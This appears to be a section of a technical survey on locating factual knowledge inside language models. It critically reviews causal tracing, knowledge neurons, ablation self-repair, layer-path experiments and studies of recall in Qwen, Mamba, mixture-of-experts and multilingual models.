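If two-step questions fail because upper layers can't use knowledge stored in lower ones, there has to be some way of telling which layers store a fact. Researchers usually argue for a location in three steps:

1. Restoring one internal vector in a damaged run brings back the right answer.
2. That vector therefore carries the fact.
3. The weights that produced the vector therefore store the fact.

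Step 1 is an experimental result that depends heavily on the setup. Steps 2 and 3 are inferences, and either can be wrong even when the experiment works.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the experiment, causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It takes three runs. In the *clean run*, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save its vectors at every layer and position. In the *corrupted run*, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, with three times the standard deviation of the model's input vectors, and the model usually stops predicting the answer, "Seattle". The *restored run* uses the same noisy input, but the researchers replace the vector at one layer and position with the one saved from the clean run. The model then computes the rest normally.

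Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run and $P_{*,h}[o]$ its probability after they restore the vector $h$. The *total effect* of the noise and the *indirect effect* of the vector are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. Suppose, for illustration, that restoring one vector raised it to 0.462. The indirect effect would be 0.461, half of the probability lost to the noise.

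Meng and colleagues averaged such measurements over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, numbered from 0) completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

| What they restored | Position | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector after layer 15 | last subject token | 8.7 |
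| Ten MLP outputs, centred on layer 17 | last subject token | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs, centred on layer 32 | last position | 8.0 |

The effect at the last position is unsurprising, because the model predicts the answer from that position, but the effect at the end of the name, many layers earlier, was a discovery. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports similar traces in GPT-J, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports them in four recent models.

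Meng and colleagues hypothesized that each MLP in the middle layers takes in a vector that identifies the subject and adds stored properties to it, and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated sum to the last position. They also conjectured that any of these MLPs could store a given fact equally well. Their hypothesis therefore concerns a range of layers, although people often cite it as if tracing had found one layer per fact.

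### How much of the answer comes back

Restoring the best single vector recovers a little under half of the total effect. Restoring the output of one MLP has a negligible effect, and the 6.6-point figure comes from restoring ten consecutive MLPs at once.

The best place also seems to differ between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective block of ten MLPs and the most effective position separately for each prompt, the answer's average probability reached 23.6%, close to the clean value, compared with 15.0% for the best single choice for all prompts. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements inflates the 23.6% figure, but some individual traces clearly depart from the pattern. The important token was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric.

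In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how far such results depend on the method. They compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as the Colosseum instead of the Eiffel Tower. In GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak for the MLPs around layer 16, but with replacement the peak was hardly noticeable. Across block sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

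They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as hiding the subject. Their evidence comes from testing GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The heads that copy the answer normally give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When noise is added to the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

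Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. The two methods also measure different things, because a swap preserves whatever the two landmarks share, such as being in a European capital, and so leaves less to restore. Meng and colleagues found similar traces with several kinds of noise, but comparing kinds of noise doesn't show how noise differs from real names.

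The choice of metric matters too. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the tokens in the middle of the name. With noise, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle ones when they measured the probability of the right answer, but 0.77 times the effect when they measured the gap between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's score. With swapped names, the ratios were 4.33 for the probability and 1.22 for the gap.

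Restoring several layers together also exaggerates the peak. For blocks of three, five and ten MLPs, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects. A block may perform a computation that no single layer could, or restoring it may keep corrupted information from spreading between its layers. Measuring effects in probabilities can also produce this result, even when the layers contribute independently. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the right one's logit is 4 below the other's, and restoring each of five MLPs adds 1 to it. Restoring one MLP raises the right answer's probability from 1.8% to 4.7%, a gain of 2.9 percentage points. Restoring all five raises it to 73%, a gain of 71 percentage points, which is nearly five times the sum of the separate gains.

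### The fact, or only the subject?

Even a perfect restoration would leave step 2 in doubt. Restoring the input vectors of all the subject's tokens would undo the corruption and fully recover the answer, but those vectors only identify the Space Needle. Later layers produce its location. A restored vector at layer 15 could also identify the subject without containing its location.

Meng and colleagues ran a further test that partly addresses this. They restored a clean vector at the last subject token, but held the MLP outputs at that position at their values from the corrupted run. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead caused no such change. So the middle MLPs must process an early vector before it is useful, and they have done this by the higher layers.

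Their function is less certain. Part of their work may be putting the name together, which takes GPT-2 XL many layers. The frozen outputs also keep adding information about a scrambled subject, so they aren't neutral. And the test leaves the MLPs at later positions unfrozen, so they could look up the fact there.

Rephrasing the prompt creates another difficulty. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, traced the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL with three prompts:

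| Prompt | Layer found by the trace |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

For the Space Needle, two phrasings led to layers 18 and 14. These are only a few case studies, and Benz and colleagues note that the results tend to fall in a similar region of the model.

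The last two Eiffel Tower prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the causal mask makes their clean vectors at those tokens identical at every layer. If both peaks lie within the name, the shift from layer 16 to layer 20 can't reflect a difference in where the weights added "Paris" to those vectors. It must come from how later tokens use the vectors, or from chance differences in the noise. The peak of a trace therefore depends partly on how the model uses a vector, and it isn't a reliable sign of which layer wrote the fact into it.

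### Knowledge neurons

Another line of research skips the vectors and looks for the responsible neurons directly. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an older 12-layer model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They gave each MLP neuron at the position of the blank a score:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

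Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the probability of the right answer when the activation is a fraction $\alpha$ of that value. Since only one neuron changes, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, so the score uses gradients to calculate how much the probability of the right answer falls when that neuron is knocked out, meaning its activation is set to zero.

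Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly for many phrasings of the same fact, which left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. We can learn little about BERT from this small number, because they adjusted the cutoff for each relation until the average lay between 2 and 5. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, which left most of it in place. Doubling the activations raised the probability by 31% on average. The same changes to the most active neurons had almost no effect.

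Most of these neurons were in the top layers. Meng and colleagues located recall in the middle layers, at the subject's name, so the two methods probably detect different stages of the process. A late neuron at the blank may do no more than raise the score of "Dublin" once the rest of the model has computed the answer.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that the same search also finds neurons for grammar. In BERT, one neuron stood out for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing such neurons shifted the probabilities but rarely changed the model's first choice. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The grammar result shows that the method isn't specific to facts. But their conclusion depends partly on how knowledge is defined, because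 a fact in a model that predicts words will always show up as a tendency to produce certain words in certain contexts.

The results of Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, are more damaging. They searched for the neurons associated with each phrasing of a fact, then calculated what share of those neurons turned up for more than one phrasing. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts fell below their consistency threshold under all three search methods, and the average share for these facts was about 3%. The 77% figure depends on the threshold, but even the facts that passed had an average share of only 16 to 19%.

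Chen and colleagues also tried erasing facts by setting the weights of the neurons to zero. Erasing the neurons for one phrasing of an inconsistent fact scored 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1, on that phrasing and 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings together raised the score on the others to 0.40, but it doubled the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. They suggest that these neurons are associated with the question more than with the fact, and that attention determines which of them become active.

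### Compensation after a knockout

Knockouts have a more general problem, which affects any search that ranks components by how much worse the answer gets without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B model, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's score. The *total effect* is the change in the final score when researchers replace that output with one from another prompt and let all later layers recompute. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input they may need.

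The later layers compensated for the loss. When one attention layer was removed, another one further up contributed more to the answer, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top choice, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, if an attention layer normally adds 2.0 to the score of "Apple", removing it might lower the final score by only 0.6. A researcher who looked only at the final score would underestimate the layer's contribution by more than two thirds.

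Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation after removing single attention heads, in several model families and in ordinary text. It was incomplete on average, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the effect that was removed. Perhaps 30% of it came from layer normalization, which divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the vector smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

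Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that the components involved aren't reacting to damage at all. They asked four models from different families whether statements were true or false, and varied the signal in one or two neurons that were important for the verdict. At a dose of $\lambda = 1$ the signal has its normal strength, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it favours the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

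$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A component with $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ (invented values) contributes −1.5 in the normal model, which works against the right verdict, and 0.5 without the signal. It follows the same rule in both cases, although the change makes it appear to compensate for the signal's loss. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues tested only components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ in other components. The linear relationship holds only for doses between −1 and 1.

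Testing components by removing each one alone can miss important ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier research had identified as backups. Ranking heads by the damage from these single removals barely distinguished the backups from other heads (AUROC 0.60). Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed worked far better (AUROC 0.94).

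Most of this evidence concerns components that write to the last position, where the model produces its answer. It doesn't establish that the early MLPs at the subject's name have backups too.

### Which layers are enough?

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for redundancy in how models process the name itself. They tested which layers have to process the name for the model to answer correctly, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

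Their first operation, *lock*, finds the point at which the name needs no more processing. With $x_e^{\ell}$ for the vectors at the entity's tokens after layer $\ell$, it sets

$$x_e^{\ell+k} \leftarrow x_e^{\ell} \quad \text{for all } k > 0$$

In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the vectors at "Angela Merkel" stay frozen from layer $\ell$ upwards, while all other positions are updated as normal and can still read from them. The path ends at the earliest layer $\ell$ for which the model still outputs "German".

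The second operation, *isolate*, tests whether a chosen set of layers is enough. It needs a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". The first chosen layer receives the original input vectors for "Angela Merkel", and each later chosen layer receives the output of the previous chosen one. The layers in between receive the vectors for "Bill Gates". If the model still answers "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name.

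Hochman and colleagues find a path by starting from the input vectors, jumping to the highest layer that preserves the answer, and repeating from there. In their worked example, the lock succeeds at layer 9. A jump to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but a jump to layer 4 preserves "German", and the next jump leads to layer 8. The resulting *primary path* can't extend beyond the layer found by the lock. When they search again without this limit, they often find a second, *alternative path*.

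| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average end of primary path (counted from 0) | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average skip in primary paths, in layers | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average end of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average skip in alternative paths, in layers | 6.46 | 10.4 |

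Primary paths average 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the input vectors as a step. Finding a fact therefore takes several layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one layer stores it. The claim that the process is "non-contiguous" fits Qwen much better than Llama, where two thirds of the primary paths use every layer from the first to the last one needed.

For about a third of the prompts in each model (35.4% and 32.8%), the researchers could also join the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer.

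By the paper's definition, the attribute is available on average by layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen. But the lock freezes only the name, so the MLPs at the last position can still look up the fact. Nief and colleagues found that this late lookup was especially strong in Llama 3 for newly learned facts. The vector at "Merkel" might therefore contain "German" by layer 5, or it might only identify Merkel well enough for a later lookup.

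Further tests suggest that the final vector often isn't enough. Hochman and colleagues placed the vectors from the end of the primary path in all higher layers and the vectors for the other entity in all lower layers. Llama then failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Other positions apparently also get information from the name at earlier points along the path. Some of the failures may instead have occurred because the lower layers supplied information about Bill Gates, which competes with the right answer.

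Hochman and colleagues also used Patchscopes to test whether the model could write out the entity's full name from a vector on the path. It could do so at some point on only 12.9% of primary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, and on 9.1% and 6.6% of alternative paths. Evidently, the model can recall a fact without first forming a vector from which the name can be decoded. It may still identify the entity, because a vector can single out Merkel without containing the spelling of her name in a form that Patchscopes can recover. The instruction vector that Morand and colleagues trained recovered names far more often, though in other models.

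The search is greedy, taking the longest possible jump each time, so it never tries most combinations of layers and probably undercounts the usable paths. In most of the prompts the relation comes before the name, as in the Merkel example, so the name's vectors can already depend on the question. Too few prompts had the opposite order to establish a difference between the two.

The position of the alternative paths also depends on the intervention. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the latest vector from the path instead of vectors for another entity, the average number of steps hardly changed, but the paths ended later, at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9 in Llama and at 20.9 instead of 18.1 in Qwen. Nobody knows whether a model ever uses these paths without intervention. Hochman and colleagues say the paths may be degenerate leftovers of training.

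### If many sets of layers suffice

The number of paths that lead to a fact doesn't show how many times the model stores it. Suppose that layers 0, 1, 2 and 4 are enough to get from "Merkel" to "German", and so are layers 0, 1, 9 and 13. The model may store the association twice, in layers 4 and 13. It may also store it once, in layer 1, and use the later layers in each path only to convert the result into a form that attention can read. Or the lookup may happen at the last position, in which case both paths only prepare the name.

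In one strict sense, "layer 1 stores the fact" means that every route to the answer depends on an association in that layer's weights. To support this claim, researchers would have to show that layer 1 belongs to every set of layers sufficient to produce the answer. They would also have to show that it contributes something specific to Merkel's language, since an early layer could be indispensable merely because it assembles names. Hochman and colleagues' results make this strict claim doubtful for most single layers but don't rule it out, because a fact's primary and alternative paths may overlap.

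A weaker claim is that a layer contributes to the fact in an ordinary run. Many layers can contribute at once, to different degrees. This fits the traces, in which ten MLPs together have a clear effect and one alone has hardly any, and it fits Meng and colleagues' original picture, in which each middle layer adds something to a growing sum. Anyone making this claim should state the prompt, intervention and score it rests on, because changing any of them can change which layer shows the largest effect.

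A layer can store a fact without keeping it in a particular place. The Hebbian memory, for example, spreads each fact over its whole matrix. Kowshik and Feucht explain in *Factual Association* (2024) that a matrix can also hold more facts than perfect retrieval would allow, if we accept some error. In such a layer, every weight may help store thousands of facts, so a search for a few neurons per fact would fail even though the layer stores them all.

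Hochman and colleagues suggest that edits may work by changing a necessary step in processing a name, regardless of where the fact is stored. This could explain why tracing is a poor guide to the best layer to edit. The most direct evidence about storage comes from comparing a model's weights before and after it learns something. Nief and colleagues moved newly trained weights into an older copy of the same model. When the copy gained the new fact, those weights must have supplied what was missing. Running the same test on facts from the original training requires a copy of the model from before it learned them.

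## Whether the account holds in other models and languages

The evidence that early MLPs add facts to the vector at a name comes largely from GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments on newer transformers in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They concluded that Alibaba's Qwen models differ in that their early attention layers contribute more to recall than their MLPs do.

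### Three tests on 17 models

The 17 models have between 124 million and 14 billion parameters. Five are GPT models, three are Llama 3 models, five are Qwen2.5 models, and four are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. The 17 models therefore come from only three families. Choe and colleagues used 100 CounterFact prompts that the models complete correctly, and intervened at the last subject token.

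The *restoring* test is causal tracing, applied separately to attention and MLP outputs. Early MLPs had the clearest effect in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2-1B, while early attention stood out in Qwen2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek version. The larger Qwen models showed early effects from both.

The *severing* test is Meng and colleagues' follow-up, which restores a vector but keeps either the attention or the MLP outputs noisy. To choose which layers to sever, Choe and colleagues measured how unevenly the restoring effect was spread over a model's $L$ layers, using the Gini coefficient:

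$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |e_i - e_j|}{2L\sum_i e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the effect of layer $i$. Four layers with effects of 2 each give $G = 0$, while effects of 0, 0, 0 and 8 give 0.75. Attention's effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B was highly concentrated in one early layer. Yet severing the most concentrated attention layers reduced the effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLPs. The reductions were 11% and 89% for Llama 3.2-1B, and 31% and 70% for GPT-2 XL. By this test, Qwen looks much like Llama, and attention matters more in GPT-2 XL, the model on which the standard account is based, than in the other two.

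The *knockout* test set the attention or MLP outputs to zero in five consecutive layers and measured a looser version of the attributes rate, which counts a token as correct if its meaning is close enough to that of a word from the subject's Wikipedia paragraphs, according to a separate language model. Removing early MLPs lowered the rate substantially in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing early attention also lowered it substantially.

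The split only partly follows model families. Removing early attention also made Llama 3.2-3B lose many attributes, although restoring its attention had no clear effect. GPT-2 Large showed an early attention effect in the restoring test. Of the DeepSeek versions of Qwen, the 14-billion-parameter model depended on both components, and the 7-billion-parameter model gave inconsistent results.

Choe and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' designs but found none. The number of attention heads, for example, doesn't separate the groups, because GPT-2 XL has 1,200, which is between Qwen2.5-1.5B's 336 and Qwen2.5-14B's 1,920. MLP width, vocabulary size and the type of attention don't separate them either.

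### Why the tests disagree

Choe and colleagues trust the knockout more than the severing test. They argue that information one attention layer fails to deliver can still arrive through another, whereas an MLP works on each token separately, so severing it cuts the computation directly. This is plausible, since the knockout removes five layers at once. But the argument applies to every transformer, so it doesn't explain why severing attention did more harm in GPT-2 XL than in Qwen. They also cite the Gini coefficient as support for attention's importance in Qwen, but it measures only how unevenly an effect is spread, so multiplying every $e_i$ by ten leaves it unchanged.

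All three results could also be explained if early attention brings the first pieces of a name to the last one, as it does for split words in Llama 2-7B. Knocking out that attention would leave the vector at "nea" without "Piet" or "Men". The MLPs could not then look up Pietro Mennea, and his attributes would disappear even though the weights still stored them. Restoring clean attention in a noisy run would supply the missing part of the name. Severing attention would have little effect when the restored vector already contained the full name, but severing the MLPs would still prevent them from adding the facts.

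One of Choe and colleagues' controls seems to count against this explanation. They repeated the restoring test with 100 prompts whose subjects are single tokens, which need no assembly, and early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen than in the GPT models. So attention can't matter in Qwen only because it joins the pieces of a name. But the control doesn't show that attention stores facts. The noise affected only the subject's token, and an attention head can read from its own position. Its clean output may therefore identify the token, which would help the model wherever the fact is stored. Repeating the knockout with single-token names would be more informative, because if the attributes still disappeared, failed assembly could hardly be the reason.

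The control also showed that, with single-token subjects, the token right after the name became more important in all the models. Choe and colleagues suggest that a short name leaves too few positions for the model to gather facts, so the model does some of this at the next token.

A different method makes Qwen look less exceptional. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, estimated the effect of restoring each component from gradients. For a component with clean output $h$ and noisy output $\tilde h$, the estimate is

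$$\left|\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial \tilde h}\cdot(h - \tilde h)\right|$$

where $D$ is the difference between the model's clean and noisy predictions. In the text models they examined, which included Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-7B, both attention and MLPs mattered in the early layers at the entity's tokens. Both also mattered in the middle and late layers at the last position. The estimate is only approximate, and it doesn't reveal what either component contributes.

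Venhoff and colleagues mainly studied models that answer questions about pictures. In three models that combine an image encoder with Llama, a probe could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle layers onwards, too late for the early MLPs to look up facts about it. On questions that only the original text model answered correctly, they copied its early MLP outputs into the picture model. This recovered 35% of the accuracy gap, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. Early MLPs therefore supply something needed for recall in these Llama models, although the copied outputs could contain the object's identity as well as facts about it.

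### Recall without attention

Mamba, a design from 2023, has neither attention nor separate MLPs. It is a *state-space model*, which carries information forward in a summary of fixed size, $s_t$, and updates that summary at every token:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t u_t \qquad\qquad y_t = C_t s_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the input at token $t$ and $y_t$ is the output. The matrices depend partly on the current token, so the model keeps more of the old summary at some tokens than at others. Each layer still adds its output to a residual stream.

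In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) ran causal tracing on Mamba-2.8b, replacing the subject with another one instead of adding noise. Across 400 facts, restoring vectors had strong effects at the last subject token in the early and middle layers and at the last position in the late layers, as in transformers. At the last position, restoring a vector did almost nothing up to layer 46 (of 64, counted from 1) but brought back the whole answer soon after. Linear maps from subject to answer were more than 50% faithful for 10 of 26 factual relations, compared with 11 in the similarly sized Pythia 2.8B.

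Unlike GPT-2 XL, whose MLPs matter only at the name, Mamba has no component that matters only there. In Mamba, the matrix that writes each layer's output to the residual stream has the largest role both at the name and at the end of the prompt. So the two models are more alike in where recall happens than in how roles are split between components.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also stopped chosen tokens from passing information to any later token. Blocking the subject's tokens hurt performance in the earliest layers and again in layers 43 to 48. They attribute the early harm to the model needing to collect the parts of a name, and the later harm to it needing to transfer information about the subject. Blocking only the last subject token had a marked effect around layers 20 and 21, which suggests that the model has put the name together by then. Each block cuts off all later tokens at once,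 so this method can't isolate the information that passes directly to the last position.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) found a way to cut single connections between tokens in Mamba. Applying the update rule repeatedly shows that token $j$ contributes to a later token $i$ through the product $C_i A_i A_{i-1}\cdots A_{j+1} B_j$. Setting this product to zero removes the connection, much as attention knockout does in transformers. They cut connections in nine layers at a time, using 672 facts that all their main models recalled correctly. Cutting the connections from the subject to the last position in the later middle layers reduced the answer's probability in GPT-2 and in every Mamba model.

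GPT-2 depends on the relation most in the very early layers, while the Mamba models depend on it only in the later ones. Some of the Mamba results are hard to interpret. Endy and colleagues don't explain why, in Mamba-1, blocking the last token's access to its own input in the last nine layers raised the right answer's probability to nearly 1, however unlikely the answer had been before.

Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the shared pattern comes from predicting text from left to right, because the end of a name is the first point where recognising the subject is both possible and useful. This can't be the whole explanation if *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* is right that models which fill in masked words have the same two sites, with recall more spread out.

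Many newer models combine recurrent and attention layers. Qwen3.5 uses three recurrent layers for every attention layer, according to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), so findings about attention in Qwen2.5 may not apply to it. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that earlier research had not separated what the two kinds of layer contribute to retrieval in such models.

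### Facts spread over experts

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large one. A router scores them for each token and uses only the best few:

$$m = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} g_j\, E_j(x)$$

Here $E_j$ is an expert and $g_j$ is its weight. This raises the possibility that a particular fact belongs to a particular expert.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, looked for such experts in two models. They added noise to the subject, restored a layer's combined expert output at the last position, and then restored single experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, restoring layer 44 of 48 had the strongest effect, and one expert there accounted for 51% of that effect on average. Restoring that expert's output from a different fact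 did not help, so the effect was specific to the fact. But restoring its original output never made the right answer the model's first choice. In Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts per token, the most promising expert helped less than the other active one, and only the pair together did better than comparable sets of experts.

These experiments concern late processing at the last position and don't test enrichment at the name. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It compared three mixture-of-experts models with three ordinary ("dense") ones, scoring each neuron by how much adding its output directly raised the log-probability of the answer. A neuron that adds a fact early, for a later head to extract, would score poorly on this measure. The MLP contribution peaked 83 to 85% of the way through the layers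 in the mixture-of-experts models and 78 to 90% in the dense ones.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, compared languages instead of adding noise. They asked Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters, 12 billion active per token) the same questions in 12 to 42 languages. For each question, they looked for experts that the router favoured more in languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it didn't. They filtered out experts that many questions use, then switched off the remaining candidates, usually about 20 out of roughly 6,000 experts. GLM then failed on 48% of the question-and-language pairs it had got right, and Qwen on 36%. Switching off random experts caused failures in about 5% of cases, and switching off the experts chosen for another question did so in about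 7%.

The contrast is large, but the baselines are weak. Each token uses only 8 of 128 experts per layer, so the random sets probably included many experts that contributed little to processing the question. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues used a stricter control by comparing their expert with others active on the same prompt.

The selected experts were spread over many layers, but Bandarkar and colleagues excluded the first five or six layers from the search, assuming that these handle low-level language processing, and averaged the routing over all tokens. Their results therefore can't show whether the early layers at the name's tokens do what the standard account expects. The method also works only for facts that a model recalls in some languages but not others, and switching off experts did less damage when the model was right in more than 80% of languages.

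Easily recalled facts may have more backup routes, and mixture-of-experts models may have more such routes in general. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, removed the ten most important attention heads from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and from the dense OLMo-7B. The share of prompts with the right answer among the top ten predictions fell by less than 10% in OLMoE and by about half in OLMo, even though ten heads are 4% of OLMoE's total and only 1% of OLMo's. But OLMoE also trained on twice as much text, with a different mix of sources, so its experts may not be the cause of the difference.

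### Recall outside English

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts, each in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. Using vocabulary projection at the last position, they found that the English answer often appears at an earlier layer than the answer in the prompt's language. On correctly answered Japanese prompts, for example, the English answer starts to rise around layer 10 and ranks first on average at layer 21 of 28. The Japanese answer overtakes it only in the last few layers.

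Several steps seem to be the same in all six languages. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject or the relation does the most harm in layers 10 to 20, whether or not the prompt is in English. Removing the five attention heads that matter most for a relation in English also lowers accuracy on prompts the model had answered correctly in other languages.

This suggests a shared route through English, but the model may not always use it. For 123 of the 508 correct answers in languages other than English, the right English answer did not rank first at layer 21. Some of these answers may have appeared in English at another layer, or in a form that vocabulary projection missed.

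The model answered only 21% of the non-English prompts correctly. In about a fifth of its errors, the right English answer ranked first at layer 21, but the model failed to convert it into the prompt's language. In the remaining errors, the English answer did not rank first at that layer. The relation was already weaker at layer 16, where a word for it ranked first at the last position in 43% of English prompts but only 33% of non-English ones.

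Each kind of failure has its own repair. To improve the conversion, the researchers took the average vector at the last position for prompts that ask for a translation, and subtracted the average for factual prompts:

$$\Delta = \bar h_{\text{translation}} - \bar h_{\text{recall}}$$

Adding $\Delta$ at layer 21 raised the rate of successful conversion from 40% to 68%. A second vector, averaged from prompts that include five solved examples and added at layer 3, was meant to improve recall itself. With both additions, accuracy rose from 2% to 42% on Chinese prompts and from 6% to 34% on Japanese prompts, but only from 46% to 48% on French prompts.

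The recall vector produced most of this effect by itself, and it also raised accuracy in English from 61% to 72%. It may therefore work partly by specifying what kind of answer to give, which could help in any language. Giving the model the five examples directly worked better than the vectors.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues didn't examine enrichment in the early layers, where vocabulary projection is unreliable. It remains unclear whether the model adds the same facts to the vector of a Japanese name as to that of its English equivalent, or whether the two representations converge only in later layers. Larger models also have trouble recalling the same facts in every language. GLM-4.5-Air answered only 9 of Bandarkar and colleagues' 783 questions correctly in every language, though many of the questions are obscure.

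### The evidence for each step

The last row covers a route outside the standard account, in which the model looks up or strengthens the answer at the last position.

| Step | Models tested | Kind of evidence | Agreement or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the name | Twelve transformers with up to about 7 billion parameters; Mamba-2.8b | Patching of split words (Busigin and Pinter); blocked information flow (Sen Sharma and colleagues) | All twelve transformers use attention and MLPs, at depths that correlate with position encoding; the Mamba evidence is indirect |
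| Registering the entity | Transformers from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Grouping of names by entity (Sakata and colleagues); changes to single neurons (Yona and colleagues) | Most names group by entity; single-neuron entity cells work much better in Qwen2.5-7B than in other families |
| Enrichment | 17 transformers with up to 14 billion parameters; Mamba-2.8b | Restoring, severing and knockout (Choe and colleagues); gradients (Venhoff and colleagues) | Agreement on the early or middle layers at the name; conflict over attention and MLPs; path lengths differ between Llama and Qwen |
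| Relation transfer | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and newer transformers with about 3 to 8 billion parameters; Mamba | Blocked attention (Geva and colleagues); patching (Agarwal); blocked connections (Endy and colleagues) | The relation comes before the entity in transformers, but Mamba depends on it late |
| Extraction | GPT-2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mamba; attention heads in models up to Llama 3.1 70B | Blocked connections (Endy and colleagues); removal of heads (Elhelo and Geva) | Agreement that the last position needs the subject in later layers; conflict over how far the relation steers the heads |
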